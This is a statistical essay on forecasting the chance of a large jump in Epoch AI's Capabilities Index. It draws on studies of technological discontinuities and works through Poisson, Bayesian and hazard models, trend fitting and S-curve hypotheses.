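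The size of a discontinuity also depends on the curve that a researcher fits to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. However, the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had grown along a steeper, hyperbolic curve, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. The data are also often poor, although Grace would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three events on the robust list.

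### Records among 6.8 million attempts

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, analysed whole databases instead of relying on suggestions, so a task did not need a dramatic history to be included. They collected over 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks in nine domains, including superconductors, protein structures, Formula 1 racing, programming contests and AI, with 385 tasks. For each task, they marked every solution that beat all earlier ones.

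Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, supplied 85% of the solutions. Yin and Wang found the same patterns in each domain separately, so the result does not depend on Kaggle's large share. But the AI data include only 10,439 attempts, or about 27 per task, so they are unlikely to show a very long wait.

The waits between records were heavy-tailed. Most were short, but a few were so long that they contained most of the attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of setting a record, the frequency of waits would fall exponentially with their length. In these data, the frequency of a wait of w attempts falls more slowly, roughly as 1/w² or 1/w³.

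Records also accumulate more slowly than attempts. If every attempt were an independent draw from one fixed distribution, the nth attempt would have a 1/n chance of being the best so far, and going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 would add only two or three records. If every attempt had the same chance of setting a record, the number of records would grow tenfold. The real counts fall between these two cases. In Yin and Wang's model, the number of records grows in proportion to n / ln n, or about 7.5 times in this example.

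The most important finding for timing is that the more attempts have passed since the last record, the more attempts the next one tends to take. Records that come in quick succession tend to be followed by more. This makes the long-run number of records hard to predict. If records were independent, a task with an expected total of 100 would usually end up within about 10 of that number. In these data, the typical deviation grows in proportion to the expected total, so larger totals are no easier to forecast in percentage terms.

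To explain all this, Yin and Wang propose a model in which a solution consists of many components, each with its own score. Some attempts are radical resets, which draw new random scores for every component. The rest are incremental refinements, which take the best existing solution and redraw one component's score until it improves, then move on to the next. A success opens a component that nobody has worked on yet, so another success is likely to follow soon. Once a component is very good, improving it takes many tries, and progress stalls.

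The model gives a simple formula for the wait. Let n be the number of attempts so far, Q the number since the last record and W the number still to come before the next one. Then

P(W ≥ w) ≈ n / (n + w) × Q / (Q + w).

The second fraction is easier to derive. Suppose someone has drawn Q random numbers and will draw w more. Each of the Q + w numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that the highest is among the first Q is Q / (Q + w). This fraction applies to refinements, which compete only with earlier attempts at the same component. Resets compete with every reset since the beginning, so their fraction has n in place of Q. The proportion of resets to refinements cancels out because it scales past and future attempts equally.

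After 1,000 attempts, the formula gives these chances:

| Attempts since the last record | Next record takes at least 10 more | At least 100 more | At least 1,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 90% | 45% | 5% |
| 500 | 97% | 76% | 17% |

If the chance per attempt were constant, all three rows would be the same. Here, a wait that has already lasted 100 attempts has almost an even chance of lasting another 100.

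This table gives waits in attempts, not days or months. A wait of 100 attempts lasts ten months in a field that makes 10 attempts a month and two months in a field that makes 50. If the number of attempts per month grows fast enough, records can come more often even as each one takes more attempts. At the AI frontier, it is unclear what counts as an attempt. Public releases are easy to count, but most of the trial and error happens in experiments and training runs that companies never publish. The study also counts every record equally, however small the improvement, so its waits correspond to gaps between records on the ECI, not gaps between jumps.

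Yin and Wang expect closed AI development to resemble contests where entrants kept their solutions secret. In those contests, the record holder went on setting new records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's chance fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, because rivals could not refine a solution they could not see. On the ECI, which allows a rough test of this prediction, the lead instead passed to a different company in nine of the 17 steps since GPT-4. AI companies can use each other's products, read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, so the frontier may be much less closed than a secret contest.

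### Electronic parts, year by year

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) is more useful to a forecaster who needs dates, because it follows electronic components by calendar year. The data are 1.74 million product records from the catalogues of two distributors, DigiKey and Mouser. A capability is one numerical property of one type of part, such as the clock frequency of memory chips. For each year, M'Hamdi and Jeong take the 99th-percentile value (or the 1st, where lower is better), so that one mistaken entry can't set a record. The frontier is the best such value up to that year. An advance is a rise of more than 0.10 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 26%.

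M'Hamdi and Jeong analyzed 29 capabilities and grouped advances in consecutive years into episodes. Of the 63 episodes, 49 (77.8%) lasted a single year. In 73 three-year windows that began with an advance, the first gain supplied an average of 79.3% of the total improvement. With steady growth, the first year would have supplied 33%.

These numbers rule out steady growth, but chance could produce them. In M'Hamdi and Jeong's larger sample of 204 capabilities, advances occurred in 270 of 2,449 yearly observations, or 11%. If advances came independently at that rate, about 89% of episodes would last one year, because the next year would probably bring no advance. If the advances were also all the same size and nothing improved in between, the first gain would make up about 89% of the three-year total. Both actual figures are somewhat lower, though the comparison is rough because the 29 capabilities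 may have advanced more often than the larger sample. M'Hamdi and Jeong say that a claim about the mechanism would need a comparison with a model of rare events. They also note that gaps in the catalogue can make several years of improvement appear as one observation.

M'Hamdi and Jeong also tested whether market conditions help predict the next advance. Their first model used four facts about the frontier's own history, including its recent growth and the time since the last advance. Their second model added twenty market indicators, such as how concentrated the leading manufacturers were and how fast the typical product was improving. They tested both on each year from 2005 to 2023, using only earlier years to fit them. They used the usual score for this kind of test, which is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a random case with an advance than to a random case without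 one. Adding the indicators lowered this score by an average of 0.042, with an interval from 0.015 to 0.074, and lowered it in 15 of the 19 years.

The larger model's probabilities were also worse. When it gave a chance between 30% and 40%, an advance followed 10% of the time, about the overall rate. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, was 0.1048, against 0.0980 for the smaller model. Forecasting 10.9% every time, the actual frequency in the test years, would have scored 0.0975, slightly better than either model. Nobody could have known that exact frequency in advance, but the comparison is a strong argument for starting with a base rate and being slow to depart from it. Warning signs could still exist in prices, sales figures or information about research in progress, none of which the catalogues contain.

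### Whether a long wait means a longer one

All three investigations found that progress is uneven, although they measured different things. In AI Impacts' trends, a few large steps accounted for a disproportionate share of the gains. Yin and Wang found that records clustered together among the attempts, and M'Hamdi and Jeong found that most of a three-year improvement came in the first year. The three investigations do not agree on whether the time since the last advance helps predict the next one.

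M'Hamdi and Jeong estimated that the odds of an advance fall by about 9% with each year of waiting, which is in the same direction as Yin and Wang's result. To see whether this could be luck, they shuffled the advances among the years within each capability, which removes any effect of waiting, and recalculated the figure 2,000 times. An effect this strong appeared in about 5% of the shuffles (p = 0.048), which missed the stricter threshold they used because they were running four tests. When they shuffled advances only within eight-year blocks, to preserve the differences between fast and slow periods, an effect this strong appeared about 72% of the time (p = 0.716).

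The second test matters because a changing rate can make the chance of an advance seem to depend on how long ago the last one came. If a component advances often in the 2000s and rarely in the 2010s, most long waits will fall in the 2010s, and most of those will continue even longer, even if the time since the last advance has no effect on the chance in any given year.

Differences between tasks could have a similar effect on Yin and Wang's data. Suppose half of all tasks have a 10% chance of a record on every attempt and the other half have a 1% chance. After 50 attempts without a record, a task has a 99% chance of belonging to the slow half, so the next wait will probably be long, even though past attempts do not change either kind of task's chance of a record. This could account for some of the correlation but not all of it, because constant chances would make records accumulate in proportion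 to attempts, and they do not. In AI Impacts' data, 14 of the 20 trends with any discontinuity of ten years or more had at least two, which also suggests that some trends are jumpier than others.

The two studies disagree partly about why waiting matters. Whatever the mechanism, a long wait is evidence that the underlying rate is low if a forecaster does not already know that rate. M'Hamdi and Jeong's results suggest that the wait adds little once the forecaster knows the rate from a long record. In both studies a long wait goes with a lower chance of an advance, if it has any effect, so neither supports the common intuition that an advance becomes overdue.

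The ECI has too little data to settle this. Excluding the year GPT-4 spent at the top, the correlation between one gap and the next is about 0.2. Yin and Wang would predict a correlation in that direction, but chance could easily produce it with only 15 pairs. If that year is included, the correlation is slightly negative. There is only one complete gap between jumps, so no correlation can be calculated there.

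### Which technologies resemble a composite index

The ECI measures overall capability, while most of the series in these studies track a single property. AI Impacts' data suggest this difference is important. AI Impacts distinguishes features, which are desirable but not a technology's main purpose, from measures close to that purpose. Ship size is a feature, for example, while the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day is close to the purpose of a cotton gin.

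| Type of measure | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Large discontinuities in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 4.6 | 32 |
| Technical features, such as superconducting temperature | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 0.6 | 4 |

The ECI belongs with product performance, where six trends had only two discontinuities, neither of them large. Electronic components are closer to product features, so M'Hamdi and Jeong's series may well be jumpier than a composite index. But six trends is a small sample, and AI Impacts picked them by the same biased method as the rest.

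Grace considers it plausible that a composite would be smooth, because jumps on different tests come at different times and average out, but notes that a broad measure can still jump when a new kind of technology overtakes the old one. Aeroplanes got faster for years before 1919 without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far without stopping. The first that could was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. The ECI's two jumps also came from a new kind of system, the first reasoning models. Averaging does not remove a jump if a new method improves performance on many tests at once.

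Computer chess is probably the closest match in AI Impacts' collection. The Elo rating measures a program's overall strength and, like the ECI, is based on an S-shaped relation between a difference in ability and the chance of success. The rating of the best program had no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018, and Grace describes its progress as so smooth that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. Image recognition is the only other AI series in the collection. AlexNet, the neural network that won the field's main contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend covered just two years.

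By this standard, the ECI has not had a discontinuity either. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the frontier rose by 3 points a year. At that rate, o1-mini's 6.6-point gain would have taken 2.2 years, but it came in less than three months. That put o1-mini about two years ahead of the trend, well short of the ten years AI Impacts requires. At the later pace of 14 points a year, the same gain would have been only three months ahead. A ten-year discontinuity at that pace would take more than 140 points, seven times the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

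The best reference class for the ECI is therefore the small set of measures of overall performance in fields that were already improving quickly. These measures suggest that a ten-year leap is very unlikely, but annual chess ratings cannot show how often a single release gains 5 points on an index. Forecasters have to estimate that rate mainly from the ECI's own two jumps.

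## Turning a few jumps into a probability

The ECI had two jumps between GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023 and 1 September 2026. To turn that count into a probability for the next twelve months, a forecaster has to assume something about how jumps arrive. The simplest assumption is that they occur independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). Under that assumption, the chance of a jump in the coming year is a little under one half, but two events are so few that the true chance could be very low or very high.

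### A constant rate

Let λ be the average number of jumps per year. Divide a year into n short periods, each with a chance λ/n of containing a jump. The chance that none of them does is (1 − λ/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λ) as the periods get shorter. Over t years the chance of no jump is e^(−λt), so

P(at least one jump in t years) = 1 − e^(−λt).

The record covers 1,267 days, or 3.47 years. Two jumps in that time give a rate of 0.58 a year, and the chance of at least one jump in a year is 1 − e^(−0.58) = 44%. The chance is lower than the rate because some years would have two or more jumps.

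Given two jumps in 3.47 years, the exact 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.07 to 2.08 jumps a year, which corresponds to a 7% to 88% chance of at least one jump in a year. At the lowest rate in the interval, two or more jumps would occur in 3.47 years only 2.5% of the time, and at the highest rate, two or fewer would be equally unlikely. The interval assumes that the count of two is correct, which measurement error makes uncertain.

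The window has to end on the date of the data, even though no jump happened that day. Ending it at the last jump, o1 in December 2024, would give two jumps in 1.76 years and a chance of 68%, but it would leave out 623 days without a jump, almost half the record. This error always raises the estimate. If jumps arrive at a constant rate and the forecaster ends the window at the second one, the number of jumps divided by the time will on average be twice the true rate.

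Starting the window at GPT-4's release causes less trouble. That release was a jump in an older edition of the index, but if jumps come at a constant rate, one jump does not change the expected wait for the next. A window can therefore start with a jump as long as the forecaster does not count it.

### Adding a prior

The 44% figure assumes the rate is exactly 0.58. A better forecast averages over all the rates that could have produced the record, giving more weight to those that fit it well. This requires a prior, which specifies how plausible each rate was before anyone saw the data.

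The gamma distribution makes the calculation easy. It gives each rate a weight proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ), where the forecaster chooses a and b. The chance of seeing n jumps in T years is proportional to λⁿ × e^(−λT). Multiplying the two gives

λ^(a+n−1) × e^(−(b+T)λ),

which is another gamma distribution, with n added to a and T added to b. The prior therefore works like a record of a earlier jumps in b earlier years. Averaging e^(−λt) over the new distribution gives the chance of a quiet period:

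P(no jump in t years) = ((b + T) / (b + T + t))^(a+n).

The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule for choosing a prior that leads to the same conclusions whether the forecaster uses the rate of jumps or the average wait between them. Here the rule gives a = ½ and b = 0, equivalent to half a jump observed in zero years. With two jumps in 3.47 years, the chance of none in the next year is (3.47 / 4.47)^2.5 = 53%, which leaves a 47% chance of at least one. The 95% range for the underlying one-year chance is 11% to 84%, slightly narrower than before.

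Other priors that assume no knowledge of AI give different answers. Setting a to 1, which treats all rates as equally plausible, raises the chance to 53%, and setting it to 0 lowers it to 40%. A forecaster can also build an opinion into the prior. Someone who expects a jump about once in four years, and gives that opinion as much weight as four years of data, would set a = 1 and b = 4 and get 31%. The studies of other technologies don't directly supply such an opinion, so the Jeffreys prior is a reasonable default.

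### What to count as an event

Both jumps came from OpenAI's first reasoning models, released three months apart. If o1 was a more finished product of the same advance as o1-mini, the jumps were not independent, and the forecaster has seen only one episode. In that case, the exponent in the formula falls from 2.5 to 1.5, and the chance of a new episode in the next year falls to 32%.

Two unrelated jumps placed at random in 1,267 days would land within 96 days of each other about 15% of the time, so the dates alone can't rule out coincidence. The similarities between the two models are a better reason to count the jumps as one episode. Counting them as one is also safer for a forecast of at least one jump, because the second jump in a cluster is little evidence of when the next cluster will start.

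Lowering the threshold changes the result even more. The table shows the chance calculated with the Jeffreys prior, with the exact 95% interval beside it.

| What the forecaster counts | Events | Chance of at least one in a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two reasoning models as one episode | 1 | 32% | 1% to 80% |
| Steps of 5 points or more | 2 | 47% | 7% to 88% |
| Steps of 3 points or more | 3 | 59% | 16% to 92% |
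| Steps of 2 points or more | 8 | 88% | 63% to 99% |

The forecast for 2-point steps is much more precise but less interesting, because steady progress of 14 points a year would move the frontier 2 points every 52 days without any jumps. A forecaster who cares about surprises has to accept a wide interval, because there is little data on surprising steps.

The November 2026 step may count as a third jump. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 and GPT-6 Astra, the previous high, at 169. Because both scores are rounded, the step could be anywhere from 4 to 6 points. But it is only 3.6 points when measured from Gemini 4 Carbon, which is second in thezvi's figures, so it will count as a jump only if it is larger in a later edition.

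Epoch also now calculates the scores with a Bayesian model, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Bogaart and colleagues report that the switch moved scores above GPT-4's by only about 1 point on average, which is small relative to a score of 170 but large relative to a step of 4 or 5 points. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that the results also depend on how perfect scores are handled. Clipping replaces a perfect score with one slightly below 100%, because on an S-shaped curve only an infinitely capable model would be expected to get everything right. The strongest models have the most scores near 100%, so the choice of how to clip probably affects the top of the index most.

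The same blogger, Zvi, reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable 5.2 on the index. A second model at the same level makes it less likely that Fable 5.2's score was a fluke, although a flaw in the method could raise both scores.

Extending the window to 20 November makes it 3.69 years long. If Fable 5.2's step counts as a jump, the chance of a jump in the following year is 57%; if not, it is 45%. A forecaster who sees a one-in-three chance that later editions will confirm the jump can weight the two figures and get 49%. These numbers assume that no other release between June and November was a jump, so a proper update would recount every step since GPT-4 in the new edition.

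### Whether a jump is due

By September 2026 the frontier had gone 623 days without a jump, close to the average of one jump every 1.73 years. Whether another was due depends on the hazard, the chance that the next jump comes now given the time since the last one.

Under a constant rate the hazard never changes. The chance of waiting another year after s years of waiting is e^(−λ(s+1)) / e^(−λs) = e^(−λ), whatever s is. To let the hazard rise or fall, statisticians often use the Weibull distribution, in which the chance that a wait lasts longer than w is

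P(W > w) = exp(−(w/τ)^k).

The hazard is constant when k is 1, rises when k is larger and falls when k is smaller. The value of τ sets the average wait. The next table keeps that average at 1.73 years and changes only k.

| Hazard | Chance of a jump within a year, just after the last one | After 623 days | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 1) | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 23% | 68% | 84% |
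| Falling (k = 0.5) | 66% | 31% | 25% |

Three forecasters who agree on the average wait could therefore give probabilities of 31%, 44% and 68% on the same day. They have to justify the shape they choose for the distribution of waiting times by how jumps are made.

Independent discoveries would produce a constant hazard. If many researchers in several companies each have a small chance of finding something important, their combined chance stays roughly the same from month to month, so a year without a discovery does not make one more likely the next month.

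The hazard would rise with time since the last jump if jumps depended on planned generations of hardware and training runs. If every jump needed a new generation of chips, for example, one would be unlikely just after the last and much more likely once the next generation was running. Hardware does arrive somewhat unevenly. Bogaart and colleagues say signs of slower growth in new computing capacity may reflect a lull between chip generations. But a forecaster who believes in such a schedule should be able to name the data centre or training run and estimate when it will produce a model, which is better evidence than the number of days since o1. Companies also follow different schedules, so even if each one's chance of a jump rises and falls, the combined chance is steadier.

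The hazard would fall if researchers ran out of ideas. A new method often allows easy improvements, and progress slows once researchers have made them. OpenAI's second jump came 96 days after its first, and none followed in the next 623 days. The studies of other technologies also found that the chance of an advance is either lower or unchanged after a long wait.

The ECI's record, a wait of 96 days followed by one of at least 623, barely distinguishes the three hazard shapes. The constant hazard in the table fits it about three times as well as the rising one and 1.2 times as well as the falling one. This is mild evidence against jumps becoming more likely as the wait gets longer, and almost no evidence for choosing between a constant and a falling hazard.

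Uncertainty about the rate weakens the claim further, since a long wait suggests a low rate. With the Jeffreys prior, the chance of a jump within the following year was 54% in December 2025, a year after o1, and 47% by September 2026. If no jump came before September 2027, it would fall to 40%. A forecaster who knows of no schedule should therefore become slightly less confident of a jump as the wait goes on.

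### The evidence in a quiet year

A quiet year is twelve months with records but no jump, such as the year to 1 September 2026. Suppose a forecaster is choosing between two rates, one jump every four years (0.25 a year) and one jump every year. The chance of a quiet year is e^(−0.25) = 78% at the lower rate and e^(−1) = 37% at the higher one. The ratio of the two measures the strength of the evidence:

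e^(−0.25) / e^(−1) = e^0.75 ≈ 2.1.

A quiet year favours the lower rate by only about 2.1 to 1, because quiet years are quite common even when jumps come once a year on average. A forecaster who initially thought the two rates equally likely would now give the lower one a probability of 68%. Their probability of a jump in the next year would fall from 43% to 35%, which is a real change but hardly a reason to stop expecting jumps.

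The ratios multiply, so two quiet years in a row favour the lower rate by 4.5 to 1, and four quiet years favour it by 20 to 1. A year with a jump would favour the higher rate by 2.9 to 1, slightly more than a quiet year favours the lower one.

The choice of period matters here too. The 623 days since o1 favour the lower rate by 3.6 to 1, but the whole record since GPT-4, which includes two jumps, favours the higher rate by 1.2 to 1. A forecaster who started watching in 2025 and one who started in 2023 could therefore both reason correctly and favour different rates. If the rate has been constant, the longer record is the better guide because it uses all the data. It already includes the quiet year, so lowering the 47% estimate because of that year would count the same twelve months twice.

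### When the rate is changing

All these calculations assume that jumps were as likely in 2023 as in 2026, but the pace of progress has clearly changed. Epoch AI puts the trend at 6 points a year for the leading models without reasoning and 14 for reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which analyzes an older edition, dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024. If the rate of jumps changed as well, a long-run average may be wrong for both past and future years.

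When the rate varies, the λt in the formula is replaced by the expected number of jumps over the coming period, found by adding up the changing rate. If the rate doubled every year, two jumps in 3.47 years would imply 2.2 expected jumps in the next twelve months and an 89% chance of at least one, compared with 44% under a constant rate. Both jumps came in the first 644 days, whereas a rising rate would make later jumps more likely. But with only two dates, the evidence favours the constant rate by just 1.8 to 1.

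We have good reason to think the rate could rise. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions of new computing capacity have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from a factor of six in 2023. AI systems also help with the research itself. Zvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR recently estimated that AI speeds up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3.

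A speed-up like that could increase the number of jumps much more than the pace of progress, because so many steps lie just below the 5-point threshold for a jump. None of the 11 steps after o1 reached it, but by a rough calculation, two would have if each step had been 1.9 times as large, and seven would have at three times the size. These counts are close to an upper limit, since faster research does not speed up everything a new model needs, and companies could use the extra speed to release models more often instead of making each step larger.

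More laboratories could raise or lower the rate of jumps. Each new competitor adds another chance of a discovery, but its releases also split the frontier's progress into smaller steps. The record since 2024 fits the second effect at least as well as the first, because the frontier has been rising more than twice as fast as before and there has been no jump since o1.

A forecaster can give recent years more weight. With a half-life of two years, for example, a jump or a quiet month from two years ago counts half as much as one from today. The forecaster discounts both the jumps and the time in which they could have happened, then uses the same formulas as before.

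| Half-life | Jumps after discounting | Years after discounting | Simple estimate | With the Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 2.00 | 3.47 | 44% | 47% |
| Two years | 1.06 | 2.02 | 41% | 47% |
| One year | 0.56 | 1.31 | 35% | 45% |
| Six months | 0.16 | 0.72 | 20% | 44% |

The simple estimate falls as the half-life gets shorter, because both jumps are old. The estimate with the prior barely changes, but this stability is misleading. With a half-life of six months, the two jumps together count as only 0.16 of a jump, while the prior adds half a jump, so the forecast mostly reflects the prior.

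Cutting off the early years is riskier. A forecaster might start the window on 12 September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and count two jumps in 1.97 years, which gives a 64% chance. But o1-mini's jump is the reason for choosing that date, so it cannot also count as evidence of what happened afterwards. Without it, there is one jump in the same period and the chance falls to 46%.

Two jumps are too few to show which half-life is best, so a forecaster who tries several and keeps the one that fits will be fitting noise. The 17 steps between records offer a better test. The forecaster can predict each gap between records using only earlier data, find which half-life predicts best, and use it for jumps unless there is a specific reason to think jumps behave differently. If no half-life clearly beats equal weighting, a mild discount with a half-life of two years or more does little harm.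 Expected changes in computing power or AI help with research belong in a separate, explicit adjustment, because the quiet months since o1 show no rise in the rate, however they are weighted.

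## What a year of linear progress shows

In the year to 1 September 2026, the frontier rose by 12.5 points in seven small steps, and Epoch AI finds that it has followed a straight line since September 2024. This steady pace may not continue next year. In the one earlier case the ECI offers for comparison, the frontier went more than a year without a jump after GPT-4's release, then rose by the two largest steps in the series.

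### Two stretches without a jump

| | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 to Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | March 2023 to June 2024 | December 2024 to June 2026 |
| Length | 464 days | 539 days |
| Total rise | 3.8 points | 19.8 points |
| Pace | 3.0 points a year | 13.4 points a year |
| Largest step | 1.2 points | 3.2 points |
| What came next | A rise of 12.7 points in 180 days | No record for at least 84 days |

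The frontier moved more than four times as fast in the later stretch. Extending the earlier pace from Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have given a forecast of 131.5 for mid-December 2024, but OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7.

Few people expected anything like that. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) recall in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that before the first reasoning models appeared, many researchers believed capabilities were levelling off. The belief was reasonable, because METR's time horizon only about doubled in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, compared with a long-run pace of a doubling every seven months. The frontier had slowed, but it was a mistake to assume that it would stay slow.

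There were some signs of faster progress. GPT-4 had started far ahead of its rivals, so other companies could improve a great deal without setting a record. Anthropic's best score rose from 119.5 in July 2023 to 130.0 in June 2024, mostly below the frontier. The frontier also sped up, gaining 0.3 points in the 352 days before Claude 3 Opus and then 3.5 points in the next 112, a pace of about 11 points a year. Given these signs, a careful observer in June 2024 might have forecast more than 3 points a year, but hardly 12.7 points in six months.

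Nobody had these figures at the time, because Ho and colleagues didn't publish the method until 2025. The earlier pace is still uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, which is consistent with anything from no progress to about 7 points a year.

The example shows that a slow year without jumps doesn't rule out a burst of progress the next year. But one such case is no reason to expect the next slow period to end the same way, and a year without jumps is weak evidence for or against future ones.

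### A straight trend can contain jumps

Epoch fits its line to the 13 records from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. One of them, o1, raised the frontier by 6.0 points but is less than 2 points above the line. The record before it was slightly below the line, and the next one came more than three months later, by which time the line had reached o1's score. A series can therefore stay close to a straight line over two years and still contain a large step.

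Epoch's forecast also leaves room for a jump. To get a 90% interval for the next record, Epoch refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and adds the usual scatter of models around it. For 3 September 2026, the interval runs from 162.0 to 170.8. The record then stood at 162.5 in the same table, so a new model could have raised it by 8 points without contradicting the trend. The ECI supports the claim that progress is linear much better than the claim that jumps have stopped.

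### Five ways to get a straight year

Very different processes can make a year look straight, and they disagree about what happens next.

| Process | Why the year looks straight | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Constant drift | Many small improvements add up at a steady rate | About the same gain again |
| The middle of an S-curve | An S-curve is nearly straight halfway up | Smaller gains, then a ceiling |
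| Overlapping S-curves | One method takes off as another levels off | The same pace until a new method is late |
| Exponential growth on a logarithmic axis | Equal ratios take up equal distances | The same gain in points, but a far larger one in the underlying quantity |
| A jump and a plateau | A line through a low group and a high group slopes upward | Nothing until the next jump |

The jump-and-plateau pattern is the easiest to check. Suppose three releases score 140, the next three score 151, and all six are evenly spaced over a year. The best-fitting line rises by 14 points a year and accounts for 77% of the variation, even though scores were flat before and after the jump. The ECI since o1 does not show this pattern, because its 11 steps averaged 1.8 points. A chart of a single benchmark, or of only the most famous models, could easily show it.

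An S-curve is much harder to tell from constant drift. On the standard S-curve, the slope at a fraction p of the full height is proportional to p(1 − p). It stays within 10% of its maximum while p is between 0.34 and 0.66, so the curve is almost straight over about the middle third of its height. If the 19.8 points from o1 to Fable 5 were that third, the whole curve would be 63 points high and would level off near 184. It would add about 10 points in the year after June 2026 and 6 in the year after that, while constant drift would add 13 each year. The gap would reach about 10 points by June 2028, but after the first year it would be only about 3, which is no more than the uncertainty in a single score.

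If progress comes from overlapping S-curves, the forecast depends on methods that may not exist yet. If reasoning models are one of these curves, future progress depends on how much they can still improve and whether a successor is ready, and a forecaster cannot determine either from past scores.

A straight line is most misleading when the growth behind it is exponential. The ECI works like a logarithmic scale for METR's time horizon, which doubles with about every 4.7 points. If the leading model has a horizon of 24 hours, another ordinary year of 14 points would raise that to about 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks.

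Something usually has to keep multiplying for such a line to stay straight. Suppose, as a simplification, that the index depends only on computing capacity and that growth by a factor of 2.5 a year produces 14 points. If capacity merely doubled each year, the gain would be

14 × ln 2 / ln 2.5 ≈ 10.6 points.

On this explanation, progress would slow because spending or chip supply had slowed, even if the methods were as good as ever. Forecasters who favour it should therefore watch spending and chip supply, which may slow before the scores do.

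### How well one year fixes the pace

The error in a fitted slope depends on the scatter s of the scores around the line and on how widely the release dates tᵢ are spread around their average t̄:

standard error = s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)².

For six releases evenly spaced over a year, the sum of the squared deviations of the release dates from their mean is 0.70. With a scatter of 1.5 points, the standard error is 1.5 / √0.70 ≈ 1.8 points a year. With only six releases, a 95% range extends 2.78 standard errors either way, so a measured pace of 14 points a year is compatible with a true pace from 9 to 19.

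One year of data is enough to reveal a doubling of the pace, because a true pace of 28 would almost never produce a slope consistent with 14. But even a forecaster who knew that the old pace was exactly 14 would miss a rise of a third, to just under 19, about half the time in a single year of data.

A change of pace within the year is even harder to see. Suppose the pace rose steadily from 9 points a year in January to 19 in December. The scores would stay within a point of the best straight line, which is less than the scatter, so progress would look linear even though its pace had more than doubled.

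More data helps, especially over a longer period. Twelve releases in one year would narrow the range from 5 points either way to about 3, and the same number spread over two years would narrow it to 1.5. But the longer window only helps if the pace stayed the same throughout, which is often what the forecaster is trying to find out.

A scatter of 1.5 points is a fair assumption for the ECI. The 13 records on Epoch's line have a scatter of about 1.2, which would give a range of 10 to 18, but this probably understates the uncertainty. Each record has to beat the last, so a model that scores below the line often isn't a record and doesn't add to the scatter. Neighbouring models are also scored on many of the same benchmarks, so their scores can all be off in the same direction. If Fable 5's true score were at the top of its interval and the scores of the models since GPT-5 were proportionally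 too low, the pace since GPT-5 would be about a quarter higher, but the points would lie just as close to a line.

The choice of dates can matter even more. In the year to 1 September 2026 the frontier gained 12.5 points, but a line fitted to that year's seven records rises at 18 points a year, with a 95% range of 15 to 22 that excludes the actual gain. All seven records came between October and June, so the fit leaves out the flat weeks before and after and measures only how fast scores rose while records were coming. The rise between fixed dates is a better guide to where the frontier will be in twelve months because it includes those flat weeks.

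The November edition of the index shows another apparent change of pace. Its best score rose from 157 in December 2025 to 173 in November 2026, or about 18 points a year. A forecaster who had expected 14 points a year should take this seriously, but the difference is within the normal error for a single year, and Epoch had also changed its method. Formal tests for a change of slope need a longer series.

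### The S-curve hypothesis

Ge and colleagues argue that AI progress may already be past the steepest part of an S-curve. They took the time horizons of 15 leading models from METR's data, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted the curve

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where h is the horizon, d is the release date, σ is the S-shaped function used in the ECI, and γ is the ceiling. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, came out at 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve but found an inflection far in the future.

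The new curve fits the data closely, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues say the comparison is not rigorous, because they fitted the horizons directly while METR fitted their logarithms. In a direct fit, missing a three-hour horizon by 10% counts as much as missing a four-minute horizon by 18 minutes, so the last few models largely determine the curve. A logarithmic fit gives a 10% error the same weight at every horizon length. Ge and colleagues also scored both curves on the data used to fit them, so the scores are little evidence of how well either would forecast.

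Later results are strong evidence against this curve. An S-curve reaches half its final height at the inflection point, so on this curve the horizon could at most double after June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of about three hours on METR's current suite. If the curve passes near GPT-5, its ceiling is below six hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released four days before the paper's date, was 12 hours. The interval for that estimate starts at 5 hours, so it can't rule out the curve by itself, but the ECI is also evidence against the curve. The frontier gained 15 points from 10 June 2025 to 9 June 2026, the equivalent of about three doublings.

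The paper's more detailed model is harder to dismiss. It treats a model's horizon as a product of two abilities:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

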